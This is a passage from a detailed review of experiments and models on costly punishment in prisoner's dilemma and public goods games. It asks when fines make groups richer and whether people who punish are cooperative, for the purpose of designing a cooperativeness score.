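The best-known result against punishers comes from Dreber and colleagues, who added fines to the prisoner's dilemma as a third move. The 104 participants played in pairs, with a 75 percent chance of another round after each one. In control sessions, they could only cooperate or defect.

| Benefit to the other player of one act of cooperation | Cooperation without fines | Cooperation with fines | Fines as a share of all moves |
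|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 21.2% | 52.4% | 7.6% |
| 3 units | 43.0% | 59.7% | 5.8% |

Despite the extra cooperation, average payoffs with and without fines did not differ significantly. Among the players who could fine, those who did so most tended to earn least, and the five top earners in the two-unit version never fined anyone. To check whether these winners had merely been lucky in their partners, Dreber and colleagues looked at how each player responded to a defection. High earners tended to defect in return, as in tit-for-tat, while low earners tended to fine.

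Fining a defector leaves a player two units worse off that round than defecting in return, so it benefits the player only if it restores cooperation sooner than defecting would. In the two-unit version, mutual cooperation is worth one unit a round to each player, so the fine has to restore it two rounds sooner to make up the loss. Fines rarely worked that fast, and at any point a pair could expect only about three more rounds. In one match, a player fined the same defector four times in a row, the defector kept defecting, and they finished at −10 and −9.

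Strong reciprocators are expected to lose by punishing, so the punishers' losses don't show that punishing is uncooperative. The group's lack of gain is a stronger objection to fines. Cooperation more than doubled in the two-unit version, but the damage from fines offset the benefit.

Roberts replies that pairs don't need punishment, because two players can already reach full cooperation through strategies like tit-for-tat, and he concludes that the result has "no general meaning". Punishment matters in larger groups, where withholding cooperation hurts cooperators and defectors alike. Roberts is right about the scope of the result, but plenty of dealings have only two parties, and there the finding has held up. *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) paired strong players with weak ones in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Defectors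 were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Fining them as well gave no further benefit, and in some circumstances made them more likely both to defect and to retaliate.

Fehl and colleagues also ran a two-player version with 42 students. Punishment was rare because players in pairs mostly cooperated anyway, and the researchers counted only 12 vendettas in 105 pairings.

### Can the threat do the work unseen?

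Defenders of punishment can accept all these losses and still argue that they come early and that a group makes up for them once the threat alone keeps contributions high.

Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012) tested this argument in *In the long-run we are all dead* by keeping groups of four together for 30 rounds of the standard game. Ten groups had no fines, and ten had a single anonymous punishment stage per round. The other ten could have many punishment stages per round, and their players kept the same identification numbers throughout, so they could take revenge at any time.

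| Average per player and round, rounds 16 to 30 | No fines | Anonymous fines | Fines open to revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 4.5 | 14.8 | 12.5 |
| Earnings after fines | 22.7 | 27.7 | 24.3 |

The defenders' account fits the results with anonymous fines well. Punishment fell by about 70 percent from the first half to the second, and groups ended up significantly richer than those without fines. (Longer games help punishment in other experiments too.) When players could take revenge, contributions stayed nearly as high, but punishment fell by only about a quarter and the gain in earnings was not statistically significant. Two feuding groups accounted for most of the continued punishment.

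The threat of a fine can sustain contributions even when targets can retaliate, and most groups in this experiment avoided lasting feuds. But the threat of revenge can also work without being carried out. Free-riders received significantly less first-stage punishment when revenge was possible, presumably because potential punishers feared retaliation.

### Does talking prevent feuds?

A fine without an explanation is easy to misread as spite, and the defenders also argue that people outside laboratories usually say why they are punishing. Andrighetto and colleagues tested this with 192 students in Valencia, in groups of four that stayed together for 30 rounds. In the middle ten rounds, players could fine one another and then fine again in a counter-punishment stage. Some groups could not send messages. In others, players could send a message with the first fine, stating how much people should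 contribute and choosing one of three reasons. In a third set of groups, anyone who counter-punished had to write something to the target, and a fourth set had both kinds of message.

| Middle ten rounds | Average contribution | Average earnings | Earnings in the first ten rounds, without fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 10.0 | 22.6 | 25.1 |
| Message about what to contribute | 15.0 | 26.6 | 26.7 |
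| Message with counter-punishment | 15.4 | 25.7 | 24.9 |
| Both | 14.1 | 25.7 | 25.5 |

All three kinds of communication raised contributions significantly. Earnings were also higher in the last five of these rounds, though only marginally in the groups with both kinds of message. Combining the two worked no better than either alone. Counter-punishment also seemed somewhat lighter in groups that could talk. Of the reasons on offer, players chose the one about everybody being better off more than 70 percent of the time and a threat of consequences at most 10 percent of the time.

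This is good evidence that feuds are avoidable, but weaker support for fines than it first appears. Groups that could both send messages and fine each other earned about as much as they had in their first ten rounds, when nobody could fine. That is still an achievement, since earnings without fines usually decline over time. But the messages may explain most of the cooperation, because when players could send messages about what to contribute, being fined in one round no longer made them more likely to contribute in the next. The experiment had no groups that could talk but not fine, which would have helped test this. Everybody also received the same return from the pot, so the experiment does not show whether talking helps people who disagree about what is fair.

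### Which punishments deserve a minus

These experiments give good grounds for scoring escalation as conflict-proneness. Retaliating against someone who fined a free-rider destroys tokens and discourages further enforcement. Continuing the exchange after both sides have made their point destroys more tokens, and a fine far larger than deterrence requires tends to provoke a larger fine in return. Retaliating against an antisocial fine is harder to judge, because the threat of retaliation gives players a reason not to fine cooperators. Fehl and colleagues think the risk of a vendetta might limit antisocial punishment in long-term relationships.

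The case for scoring a first, proportionate fine as a minus is much weaker. Suppose a contributor fines a full free-rider four points, and the chance of a feud is 23 percent, as Fehl and colleagues found. A typical feud of four such fines would destroy 64 tokens. The other 77 percent of cases destroy 16 tokens if the target takes the fine quietly and 32 if the target hits back once. The expected loss is then between 27 and 39 tokens, which a free-rider who reforms completely makes up for in three or four rounds. This estimate is rough and probably low, because nearly half of the observed feuds were still going when the experimenters stopped them. But it shows that a first fine can leave the group better off despite the risk of a feud.

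The same fine looks worse near the end of a game, when little time is left to recover the loss, or in a pair, where withholding cooperation would have served the same purpose without harming a bystander. It also looks worse if the players have different ideas of a fair share and the punisher has not tried to find out. In those cases, a small negative score seems reasonable even for the player who fined first.

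A score can only distinguish enforcement from revenge if it records the order of the fines. If B fines D five points for free-riding and D fines B five points in revenge, each has assigned five points and received five, so a count of punishment points is the same for both.

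## When punishment makes a group richer or poorer

The experiments on whether fines pay for themselves differ in many ways. Fehr and Gächter's groups played ten rounds, Engelmann and Nikiforakis's played 30, and Dreber and colleagues studied pairs. When two such experiments disagree, it is hard to tell which difference explains the result. More than 2,500 papers deal with punishment in public goods games, according to MIT Sloan's press release *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026). The release announced a study, published in *Science* in April 2026, in which researchers varied many features of the game together in one very large experiment.

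### One game in 360 versions

*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of that study, describes a public goods game with 14 adjustable settings. One was whether players could fine each other, and the table lists the other 13.

| Setting | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Players in the group | 2 to 20 |
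| Rounds | 1 to 30 |
| Return to each player per coin in the pot | 0.06 to 0.7 |
| Size of contributions | Any amount, or all or nothing |
| Where the coins start | With the player (opt-in) or in the pot (opt-out) |
| Chat window | On or off |
| Others' earnings, fines and rewards | Visible or hidden |
| Who fined or rewarded whom | Visible or hidden |
| Number of rounds left | Known or unknown |
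| Paying to reward other players | Possible or not |
| Cost of one unit of punishment or reward | 1 to 4 coins |
| Target's loss per coin spent on a fine | 1 to 4 coins |
| Target's gain per coin spent on a reward | 0.5 to 1.5 coins |

The researchers ran the games in pairs that matched on all 13 settings and differed only in whether fines were possible. They recruited 7,100 people online. Each person took part once and had 20 coins to divide in every round.

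In the first wave, the researchers spread 160 pairs evenly over the possible combinations and ran most versions only once. Although one group's result is weak evidence about a particular version, the 160 pairs together provide a lot of evidence about how the settings combine. In the second wave, they drew 20 new pairs at random, ran each version with 8 to 12 groups, and used the results to test the patterns from the first wave.

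To compare such different games, Alsobay and colleagues rescaled each group's earnings. A group's efficiency is 0 if it earned what it would have with no contributions or fines, and 1 if it earned what it would have with full contributions and no fines or rewards. In the standard four-player game, these correspond to 80 and 128 tokens a round. B's fine reduced the combined earnings of A, B, C and D from 110 to 90 tokens, which lowered their efficiency from about 0.63 to about 0.21.

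| | Without fines | With fines |
|---|---|---|
| Share of coins contributed, first wave | 73% | 80% |
| Share of coins contributed, second wave | 74% | 82% |
| Efficiency, first wave | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Efficiency, second wave | 0.72 | 0.68 |

So people contributed more when they could fine each other, but on average their groups ended up poorer. The fall in the second wave narrowly missed statistical significance. Without fines or rewards, a group's efficiency equals the share of coins it contributes. In groups that contributed 80 percent of their coins but reached an efficiency of only 0.63, fines therefore used up roughly a sixth of the possible gain from cooperation.

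The effect of punishment varied widely around the average, depending on the version of the game. Alsobay and colleagues sorted the first-wave games into 20 clusters with similar settings. In the cluster where fines did the most harm, efficiency fell from 0.78 to 0.44, a loss of 44 percent. In the cluster where they helped most, it rose from 0.56 to 0.80, a gain of 43 percent. In the second wave, which measured each version more precisely, efficiency fell from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst case and rose from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best.

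The true range is probably narrower than these extremes suggest, because the best and worst of 20 noisy results are partly due to chance. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that real differences between versions account for a little over a third of the variation in the measured effects, which is still enough to reject the idea that fines have the same effect in every version.

The effect of fines also depends on how much a group gives without them. Fehr and Gächter's groups in Zurich gave little when they couldn't fine each other, so fines had a lot of room to help. The online groups already gave 73 percent, so fines could add at most 27 points, and any punishment reduced the gain.

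### Which settings predicted the effect

Alsobay and colleagues fitted several statistical models to the first wave, then used them to predict groups' efficiency with fines in the second wave. The models predicted this from each game's settings and the efficiency groups had reached without fines. The best model was an elastic net, a regression that shrinks the weight of unhelpful predictors, and its predictors included every pair of settings in combination. It explained 53 percent of the variance in the new games.

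They set the same task for 500 laypeople and 53 academics, six of whom had published on public goods games. The laypeople's average forecast explained 5 percent of the variance and the academics' 2 percent, so both did about as well as guessing the first-wave average every time. None of the 553 individuals beat the model. With only 20 test cases, the size of the model's lead is uncertain, and the confidence interval for its lead over the academics just includes zero. However, the academics did no better than the laypeople, which suggests that knowing the literature did not help them much in predicting what happens when many settings change at once.

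To see which settings the model relied on, the researchers shuffled the values of one setting at a time and measured how much worse its predictions became.

| Setting | Increase in prediction error when shuffled | When fines worked better |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60% | When players could chat |
| Where the coins start | 18% | With coins starting in the pot, if players could give any amount |
| Number of rounds | 11.5% | In longer games, if players could chat |
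| Rewards | 4.6% | When players could also reward each other |
| Return per coin | Very small | When the return was higher |
| Target's loss relative to the punisher's cost | About zero | No clear pattern |

Chat mattered more than three times as much as any other setting. Long games helped only when players could chat, and they helped less when players could see each other's earnings. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that people fear retaliation, or that they lose interest in enforcing a norm when they see that those who don't enforce it earn more.

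The starting point has an odder effect. Putting the coins in the pot at the start, so that players take out what they want to keep, doesn't change the possible payoffs. But it made fines work better when players could withdraw any amount, and worse when they had to take everything or nothing. Visible earnings strengthened the harmful effect and weakened the helpful one. Few experimenters would have thought to look for this, which is a good reason to vary the settings together.

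The weak influence of the price of punishment is also surprising, since a fine that takes four coins for each coin spent looks like a much better tool than one that takes one. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that the context may matter more than the mechanics of the fine, or that the model may have learned quirks of the first-wave data about prices that did not carry over to the second. The effects on group welfare could also roughly cancel, because a heavier fine deters more people but destroys more each time someone uses it.

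All the players came from the same kind of online pool, and a chat window is a crude substitute for the ways people talk outside an experiment. Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the researchers, warns in the press release of a "large gap" between these games and settings such as vaccination or recycling. The study provides much stronger evidence that the effect of fines depends on the setting than it does about what fines would do in any particular real case.

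### Why talk and time help

Andrighetto and colleagues' experiment in Valencia had no groups that could send messages but not fine. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, reported in *Punish and Voice* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2013), used a similar 30-round design, but in the middle ten rounds some groups could only fine, some could only send a message about what to contribute, and some could do both.

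In the second half of those ten rounds, average contributions were 9.9 tokens with messages alone, 10.7 with fines alone and 14.5 with both. Players with both options fined each other less than a fifth as often as players who could only fine, and earned 31 percent more over the ten rounds.

Messages alone worked as well as the combination for the first five rounds, but compliance then fell because nothing happened to people who ignored the messages. With fines alone, players had to work out by trial and error what others expected of them. This fits the online result well. If players know the expected contribution, a fine is easy to interpret and rarely necessary.

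In 2008, Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton tested the importance of time by comparing games of 10 and 50 rounds, played in groups of three who stayed together. Balliet and Van Lange (2013), in *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation*, put the effect of fines on contributions at 0.71 standard deviations in the short game and 1.95 in the long one. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* cites the 2008 experiment to support the point that groups need many rounds to earn back what punishment costs them.

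Alsobay and colleagues found that long games help only when players can chat, but in Engelmann and Nikiforakis's long games, anonymous fines made groups richer even though nobody could talk. Part of the explanation may be that contributions there had collapsed without fines. If cooperation would otherwise collapse, a long game gives fines time to make the group richer, even without chat. If the group would cooperate fairly well anyway, extra rounds may mostly add opportunities to fine.

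### When the fines land on cooperators

Alsobay and colleagues held the population constant, so their experiment can't show how much the effect of fines depends on who is playing. Herrmann and colleagues varied the population instead, running the standard game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. The students played ten rounds with anonymous fines and ten without, keeping the same partners throughout. The table shows seven of the cities.

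| City | Average contribution without fines | Average contribution with fines |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

With fines, the most cooperative students gave 90 percent of their tokens and the least cooperative gave 29 percent. Fines raised contributions in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five.

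People punished low contributors about equally hard everywhere, but antisocial punishment varied. Boston and Melbourne had very little of it, while in some other cities it was as heavy as the punishment of free-riders. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.90 (−1 would mean that the two orders were exact opposites).

In cities with a lot of antisocial punishment, low contributors also raised their contributions less after a fine, perhaps because they expected fines even if they gave more. Across groups, average contributions were about half a token higher for each extra point of average punishment aimed at free-riders, and 1.3 to 2.2 tokens lower for each extra point of antisocial punishment.

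Revenge probably explains some antisocial punishment. Players who had been fined in one round tended to fine cooperators more in the next, even though they didn't know who had fined them. Herrmann and colleagues also found more antisocial punishment in countries where survey respondents were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare-dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker.

Some of the antisocial punishment in the 16 cities may have come from what happened within the groups during ten rounds together, rather than from people in some countries simply liking to punish cooperators. Weber, Beranek and colleagues (2021), in *The Behavioural Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation in WEIRD and Non-WEIRD Societies*, ran one-shot games in the United States, the United Kingdom, Morocco and Turkey, where nobody could take revenge for an earlier round. Antisocial punishment was similar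 in all four countries, although the American and British participants contributed more, mainly because they expected others to contribute more. Earlier one-shot games in Russia and Switzerland did find a difference in antisocial punishment, so it is still unclear how much of the difference between countries depends on repeated play.

Balliet and Van Lange's meta-analysis combines 83 studies with 7,361 participants in 18 societies. On average, fines raised contributions by 0.77 standard deviations, or 0.57 after a correction for unpublished null results. The effect was larger in societies where more people say that most others can be trusted. Punishment had a large effect in the Netherlands (1.76) and none in Russia (0.03) or Greece (−0.16).

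Trust alone explained only 11 percent of the variation, though. Saudi Arabia scored about as high on trust as the Netherlands but had an effect of −0.15. The meta-analysis also covers contributions, not earnings. The online groups contributed more and earned less, so even a large effect on contributions is weak evidence that fines made a group richer.

Changing how a game pays out can overcome a local tendency towards antisocial punishment, the fining of cooperators. In *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, Fatas and Mateu (2015) had 116 students in Valencia play 20 rounds without fines and then 20 with them. In some groups, the payout depended on the sum of the contributions, as usual. Fines had little effect there, and players often fined cooperators. In other groups, the payout depended only on the lowest contribution. Players in those groups fined each other less and rarely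 fined cooperators, and the groups became significantly richer.

The reason is probably that nobody can free-ride when the lowest contribution sets the payout. A player who gives less than the others lowers their own return too, so low contributors are more likely pessimistic about the others than selfish. Once a fine gets such a player to give more, they have no reason to give less again.

### Fines that enforce a harmful norm

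In the games discussed so far, higher contributions increased the group's earnings before the cost of fines. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) includes a version of a four-player game in which they reduced those earnings. Each unit contributed returned only 0.2 units to each player, or 0.8 units to the group, so giving nothing was best for both the individual and the group.

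Without fines, players nearly reached that outcome, giving an average of 0.7 units a round. When they could fine each other, they gave 3.4. People who had given more than the others' average did most of the punishing, and most of the fines went to people who had given less, as in experiments where contributing helps.

Players who could fine each other earned 10.8 units less over the 20 rounds. The extra contributions alone would account for exactly that loss (2.7 extra units a round, with 0.2 lost on each), so the figure apparently excludes the cost of the fines.

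Players mostly said they fined others out of fairness or to raise contributions, and hardly any mentioned revenge. Abbink and colleagues then showed the instructions to new participants and paid them for correctly guessing the most common opinion about each possible contribution. More than half rated giving nothing as very inappropriate. Among participants who saw records of earlier games with fines, those who saw more punishment judged it more harshly.

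These punishers look like strong reciprocators. They contributed, paid to fine people who didn't, and tried to enforce what they took to be a fair standard. Their fines don't count as antisocial punishment, because the targets had contributed less than the punishers. An observer would have to work out the payoffs to notice that the free-riders were helping the group. Abbink and colleagues mention so-called honour killings as a much graver case of punishment that enforces a destructive norm.

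### How narrow is the efficient range?

Theorists have tried to work out when punishment beats the alternatives. *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2009) models a large population in which people meet in random pairs. One person in each pair, the donor, can give up $c$ so that the other gains $b$, give up $\alpha$ so that the other loses $\beta$, or do nothing.

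Everyone then updates the donor's reputation, which is either good or bad. The whole population uses the same rule and agrees on the result, but the result is wrong with probability $\mu$. The accuracy of reputations is $q = 1 - 2\mu$, which is 1 if reputations are always right and 0 if they are random.

Ohtsuki and colleagues checked all 576 combinations of a rule for assigning reputations and a way of acting on them. Only two ways of acting could sustain cooperation. Both involve helping people with a good reputation, but one withholds help from those with a bad one and the other fines them.

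A donor who refuses to help a good person saves $c$ but risks a bad reputation. If others respond by withholding, a bad reputation costs the donor the benefit $b$ the next time they need help. If others respond with fines, it costs $b + \beta$. Cooperation is therefore stable when

$$q\,b > c \quad \text{(withholding)} \qquad\qquad q\,(b+\beta) > \max(c,\alpha) \quad \text{(fining)}$$

Fining can therefore hold cooperation together when reputations are too inaccurate for withholding to work. But inaccurate reputations also mean that cooperators often receive fines by mistake. In the notation of Murase (2024), in *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability*, the average payoffs are

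$$\pi_{\text{withhold}} = (1-\mu)(b-c) \qquad\qquad \pi_{\text{fine}} = (1-\mu)(b-c) - \mu(\alpha+\beta)$$

Withholding help is therefore always better than fining when it can sustain cooperation. Ohtsuki and colleagues give an example with $b = 2$, $c = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 2$. Withholding sustains cooperation if fewer than 25 percent of assessments are wrong. If more than about 29 percent are wrong, the population does better when nobody helps anybody. Fining is the best option only when the error rate is between those two figures.

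Even within this range, fining achieves little. At the 25 percent end, it gives an average payoff of 0.125, while withholding would give 0.75 if reputations were slightly more accurate. If the fine rises from 2 to 2.5, the range disappears because mistaken fines reduce payoffs too much.

The result depends heavily on the kind of mistake people make about reputations. In Ohtsuki and colleagues' model, cooperators and defectors are equally likely to end up with the wrong reputation. Murase points out that defectors have good reason to disguise what they did, while cooperators want others to notice, and adds a second error to the model, in which people mistake a defection for help.

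Suppose this is the only error, and the other numbers stay the same. Withholding then works if people detect more than half of all defections, while fining works if they detect more than a quarter. Fining also costs almost nothing, because cooperators never get a bad reputation by mistake, so nobody pays a fine once everyone cooperates. Fines are therefore the best option over a much wider range when defection is hard to spot and false accusations are rare.

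### A model in which fines raise welfare

Sasaki and Uchida (2025), in *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection*, reach a more favourable conclusion with a different model. Their population contains people who never help, people who always help, and *integrated strong reciprocators*. A reciprocator who received help in the previous round helps the next person regardless of reputation. Otherwise, the reciprocator helps people with a good reputation and fines those with a bad one. Each type becomes more common when it earns more than average.

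In this model, the population ends up either with only defectors or with a stable mixture of defectors and reciprocators. The table applies Sasaki and Uchida's formulas to a case where helping costs 1 and gives 3, and each fine costs the punisher 0.5. Full cooperation would give an average payoff of 2.

| Loss to the person fined | Share of reciprocators in the stable mixture | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
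| No fines | 50% | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | None (everyone defects) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 63% | 0.96 |
| 1.5 | 70% | 1.13 |

Fines raise welfare here if the target loses more than about 0.63, roughly 1.3 times what the punisher gives up. Smaller fines make the population poorer, and very small ones eliminate cooperation, because reciprocators lose payoff by punishing but deter almost no one.

The threshold rises as helping becomes less valuable. If helping costs 1 and gives only 2, cooperation cannot last without fines, and a fine that costs the punisher 0.5 must take more than 1.41 from the target to sustain any cooperation.

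Fines also add a risk that the average payoffs in the table don't show. Without fines, the population reaches the mixture from any start that includes some reciprocators. With a fine of 1.5, it collapses into defection if fewer than about 18 percent of people are reciprocators at the start. A group that already has many cooperators can therefore gain from fines that would make a group with few cooperators poorer.

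These results rest on strong assumptions. The population is infinite, pairs form at random, and everyone knows everyone else's reputation, which is either good or bad and never wrong. Because reputations are never wrong, there are none of the mistaken fines that made punishment so inefficient in Ohtsuki and colleagues' model, so the two models' results don't contradict each other. This model also leaves out retaliation.

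Its rule for assigning reputations is also harsh. As long as there are defectors, a person who helps everyone gets a bad reputation for helping the defectors, and reciprocators may fine that person. Someone like A, who contributes and never punishes, would be a target.

### What one would need to know about the setting

The same five-point fine can therefore deserve either sign. Suppose B fines D for giving nothing, D is unlikely to retaliate, the group has 20 rounds left and can talk, and its contributions would otherwise collapse. The fine is probably an investment that everyone gains from. If B imposes the same fine in a game where contributing makes the group poorer, it only destroys tokens. To choose between plus and minus, one would need to know at least the following:

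- whether contributions leave the group as a whole better off;
- how much the group would contribute without fines;
- how many rounds remain, and whether the same players stay together;
- whether players can tell each other what they expect and why they are punishing;
- how the target's contribution compares with the punisher's, and whether cooperators in this group also receive fines;
- how reliably players know who defected, and whether they are more likely to miss a defector or accuse a cooperator;
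- whether players could withhold help from the defector alone;
- how likely the target is to retaliate.

The cost of fining someone may also belong on the list. It determines the outcome in the theoretical models but had little effect in the online experiment.

Even with all these facts, a judgment about a particular fine would be uncertain. Alsobay and colleagues' best model used every setting of the game and the group's results without fines, but still left nearly half of the variance unexplained. Anyone who can run the game several times, as researchers can with AI agents, would do better to follow their design and compare what groups earn with and without fines.

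## Whether people who punish are the people who cooperate

Because the effect of a fine depends heavily on the setting, a designer might prefer to base its sign on what it reveals about the player who imposes it. A plus sign would then make sense if players who readily fine defectors also tend to contribute readily, and a minus sign if they tend to contribute little. Strong-reciprocity theorists expect punishing and contributing to go together, and modellers have often assumed that they do. According to Weber and colleagues, evolutionary models typically leave out players who punish without cooperating.

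### Do generous people punish more?

Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) had American online workers play several games in which they could pay to benefit others, and one round each of several punishment games. According to McAuliffe et al. (2018), decisions in the cooperation games loaded on one factor and decisions in the punishment games on another. (A factor is a hidden quantity that statisticians infer from measures that rise and fall together.) Peysakhovich and colleagues concluded that people differ in a general and stable willingness to make sacrifices to benefit others, which they called "the cooperative phenotype" and which did not include willingness to punish.

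Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, looked for the same pattern among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. Only their Norwegian data, from an online panel meant to represent the whole population, included punishment. Panel members could give money to a stranger, contribute to a public good and cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. In another game, they shared money with a stranger and could then reduce the payoff of whichever of three players had kept the most.

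| Pair of measures (Norway) | Correlation | People |
|---|---|---|
| Giving and public good contributions | 0.22 | 605 |
| Public good contributions and prisoner's dilemma | 0.13 | 456 |
| Giving and prisoner's dilemma | 0.05 | 915 |
| Punishment and giving | 0.04 | 211 |
| Punishment and public good contributions | 0.05 | 95 |
| Punishment and prisoner's dilemma | 0.04 | 241 |

None of the three punishment correlations differs significantly from zero, but this is only weak evidence that they are zero. With 95 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.16 to 0.25, a range that includes the values for the cooperation games. Punishing also cost the punisher nothing in this game, so it wasn't costly punishment in the usual sense.

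Punishment did correlate (0.27) with one kind of generosity, the amount people shared in the game that ended with the punishment stage. Reigstad and colleagues suggest that people who punish expect others to punish too, and share more to avoid being punished.

Eriksson, Cownden and colleagues (2014), in *‘Altruistic’ and ‘antisocial’ punishers are one and the same*, reanalysed better data for this question, from the 16-city experiment by Herrmann and colleagues, in which fines did cost the punisher money. Within each group of four, they measured the correlation between how much each student gave in the rounds without fines and how often that student later fined low contributors when there was a chance to. The average correlation across 247 groups was −0.01, with a margin of error of about 0.07 either way. In a new experiment with 160 people in Sweden, the correlation was 0.09, also not significantly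 different from zero.

Students who often fined free-riders were about as likely to be generous as students who never did, so a large positive or negative link between punishing and cooperating is unlikely.

Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016), in *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, studied people who had been altruistic outside such games by donating a kidney. In the ultimatum game, the donors did not reject unfair offers more often than a comparison group. People who described themselves as altruistic on a questionnaire did reject them more often, but the donors and the comparison group scored about the same on that questionnaire.

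Yamagishi and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game*, found that people who rejected unfair offers were no more cooperative in trust games and prisoner's dilemmas than people who accepted them. This challenged the assumption that rejecting unfair offers and returning kindness come from the same preference for fairness.

### Free-riders who fine free-riders

Many earlier experiments found a stronger link between cooperating and punishing, with cooperators doing most of the punishing. Weber and colleagues think the usual design produces this pattern, because free-riders who contribute only to avoid a fine look like cooperators.

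Two experiments in Nottingham, with 184 and then 272 students, began with a game without fines. Each student stated how many tokens they would give for every possible average contribution by the rest of the group. About half the students in each experiment were conditional cooperators, and a little over a quarter were *dispositional free-riders*, who wrote zero every time. This method measures willingness to cooperate separately from what people expect others to do.

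The students then played a single public goods game with new partners. In groups that couldn't impose fines, the conditional cooperators gave 7.4 tokens on average and the free-riders 1.9. When fines were possible, the free-riders gave nearly as much as the cooperators. The table shows how students treated group members who had given less than they had.

| Tokens one punishment token removes | Conditional cooperators who fined | Free-riders who fined | Average spent by cooperators | Average spent by free-riders |
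|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 57% | 1.14 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 60% | 71% | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 29% | 39% | 0.56 | 0.68 |

The free-riders were slightly more likely to fine in all three versions, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Each comparison of shares involves fewer than 80 students. In the version where spending one token removes one from the target, a fine can't narrow the gap between punisher and target, so a wish to catch up can't explain why free-riders paid for fines there.

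Weber and colleagues found one difference between conditional cooperators and free-riders. When the rest of the group gave more, conditional cooperators became more likely to fine a low contributor and free-riders became less likely. They suggest that cooperators see high contributions as a sign of a standard worth enforcing. A designer who wants to use fines as evidence of character might learn more from this pattern than from the number of fines, but detecting it would take many observations of each player.

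So B, who gave 18 tokens and fined D, could be either type. A dispositional free-rider who expected a punishment stage might have done the same.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2021), in *Decoupling cooperation and punishment in humans*, separated cooperation from punishment by making a minority of players immune to fines. On average, these players learned to stop cooperating, even though the people around them cooperated a lot, but they often kept punishing others.

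### When punishing is a good sign

The best evidence for scoring punishment as cooperativeness comes from third-party punishment, in which the punisher has no stake in the offence. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) argue in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* that trustworthy people tend to lose less by punishing selfish people. People who benefit from cooperating may earn gratitude or rewards by protecting others, and they attract more partners, who can shield them from retaliation. If so, trustworthy people will punish more often, and observers can take punishment as some evidence of trustworthiness.

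Suppose half of all strangers are trustworthy and the other half are exploitative. Trusting a trustworthy stranger gains 1 and trusting an exploitative one loses 2, so trusting strangers at random loses 0.5 on average. If 40 percent of trustworthy people punish selfishness but only 10 percent of exploitative people do, four out of five punishers are trustworthy, and trusting a punisher gains 0.4 on average. The best policy is then to trust only strangers who punish.

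Now suppose observers can also see whether someone helps others directly, and that 80 percent of trustworthy people help but only 10 percent of exploitative people do. If helping and punishing are unrelated within each group, someone who punished but did not help has only about a 47 percent chance of being trustworthy, so trusting them loses money on average. Someone who helped but did not punish has an 84 percent chance. An observer who knows whether someone helped can therefore ignore whether they punished.

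Jordan and colleagues tested this online with about 1,200 pairs of people. One member of each pair first had a chance to fine a stranger who had refused to share money with somebody else, a chance to share money with a stranger themselves, or both. The other member saw what they did and decided how much money to send them. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the recipient decided how much to return.

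| Difference in percentage points | When this was the only option | When people could both punish and help |
|---|---|---|
| Extra money sent to punishers | 16 | 4 |
| Extra money returned by punishers | 8 | −0.3 |
| Extra money sent to helpers | 39 | 37 |
| Extra money returned by helpers | 25 | 22 |

When people could only punish, others trusted punishers more, and punishers were in fact more trustworthy. The last column adjusts for the other behaviour, and there punishing is no longer linked to returning money. People also punished less when they had the option of helping (30 percent against 41 percent). Jordan and colleagues think Peysakhovich and colleagues found no correlation because people in that experiment could both punish and help.

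Fear does not seem to be why observers trusted punishers. In a further experiment, the second player either sent money in a trust game, as before, or made an ultimatum offer, where a generous offer is safer if the other person might angrily reject a low one. Punishers received 16 points more than non-punishers in the trust game but only three points more in the ultimatum game. This counts against the argument that third-party punishment should get a minus sign because it reveals a vengeful character, or at least suggests that observers don't see it that way.

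The result supports giving punishment a plus sign only when there is no better evidence, and a cooperativeness score nearly always has better evidence because it includes contributions. For a score meant to predict how much people return, the weights in the last column are 22 for helping and −0.3 for punishing. The weight for punishing is uncertain by roughly five points either way, so it might be positive or negative, and up to about a quarter the size of the weight for helping.

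The punishers in this experiment also knew their partner would see what they did, and they had lost nothing to the person they fined. B lost tokens to D's free-riding, so B's fine is more like those in the public goods games, where punishers were no more generous than anyone else.

### One punishment rate, several kinds of people

A correlation near zero might mean that punishing has nothing to do with how people treat others, or that people punish for different reasons that cancel out in the average. Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, tried to separate these reasons by having 2,010 people in the United Kingdom and the United States make 12 decisions in six games.

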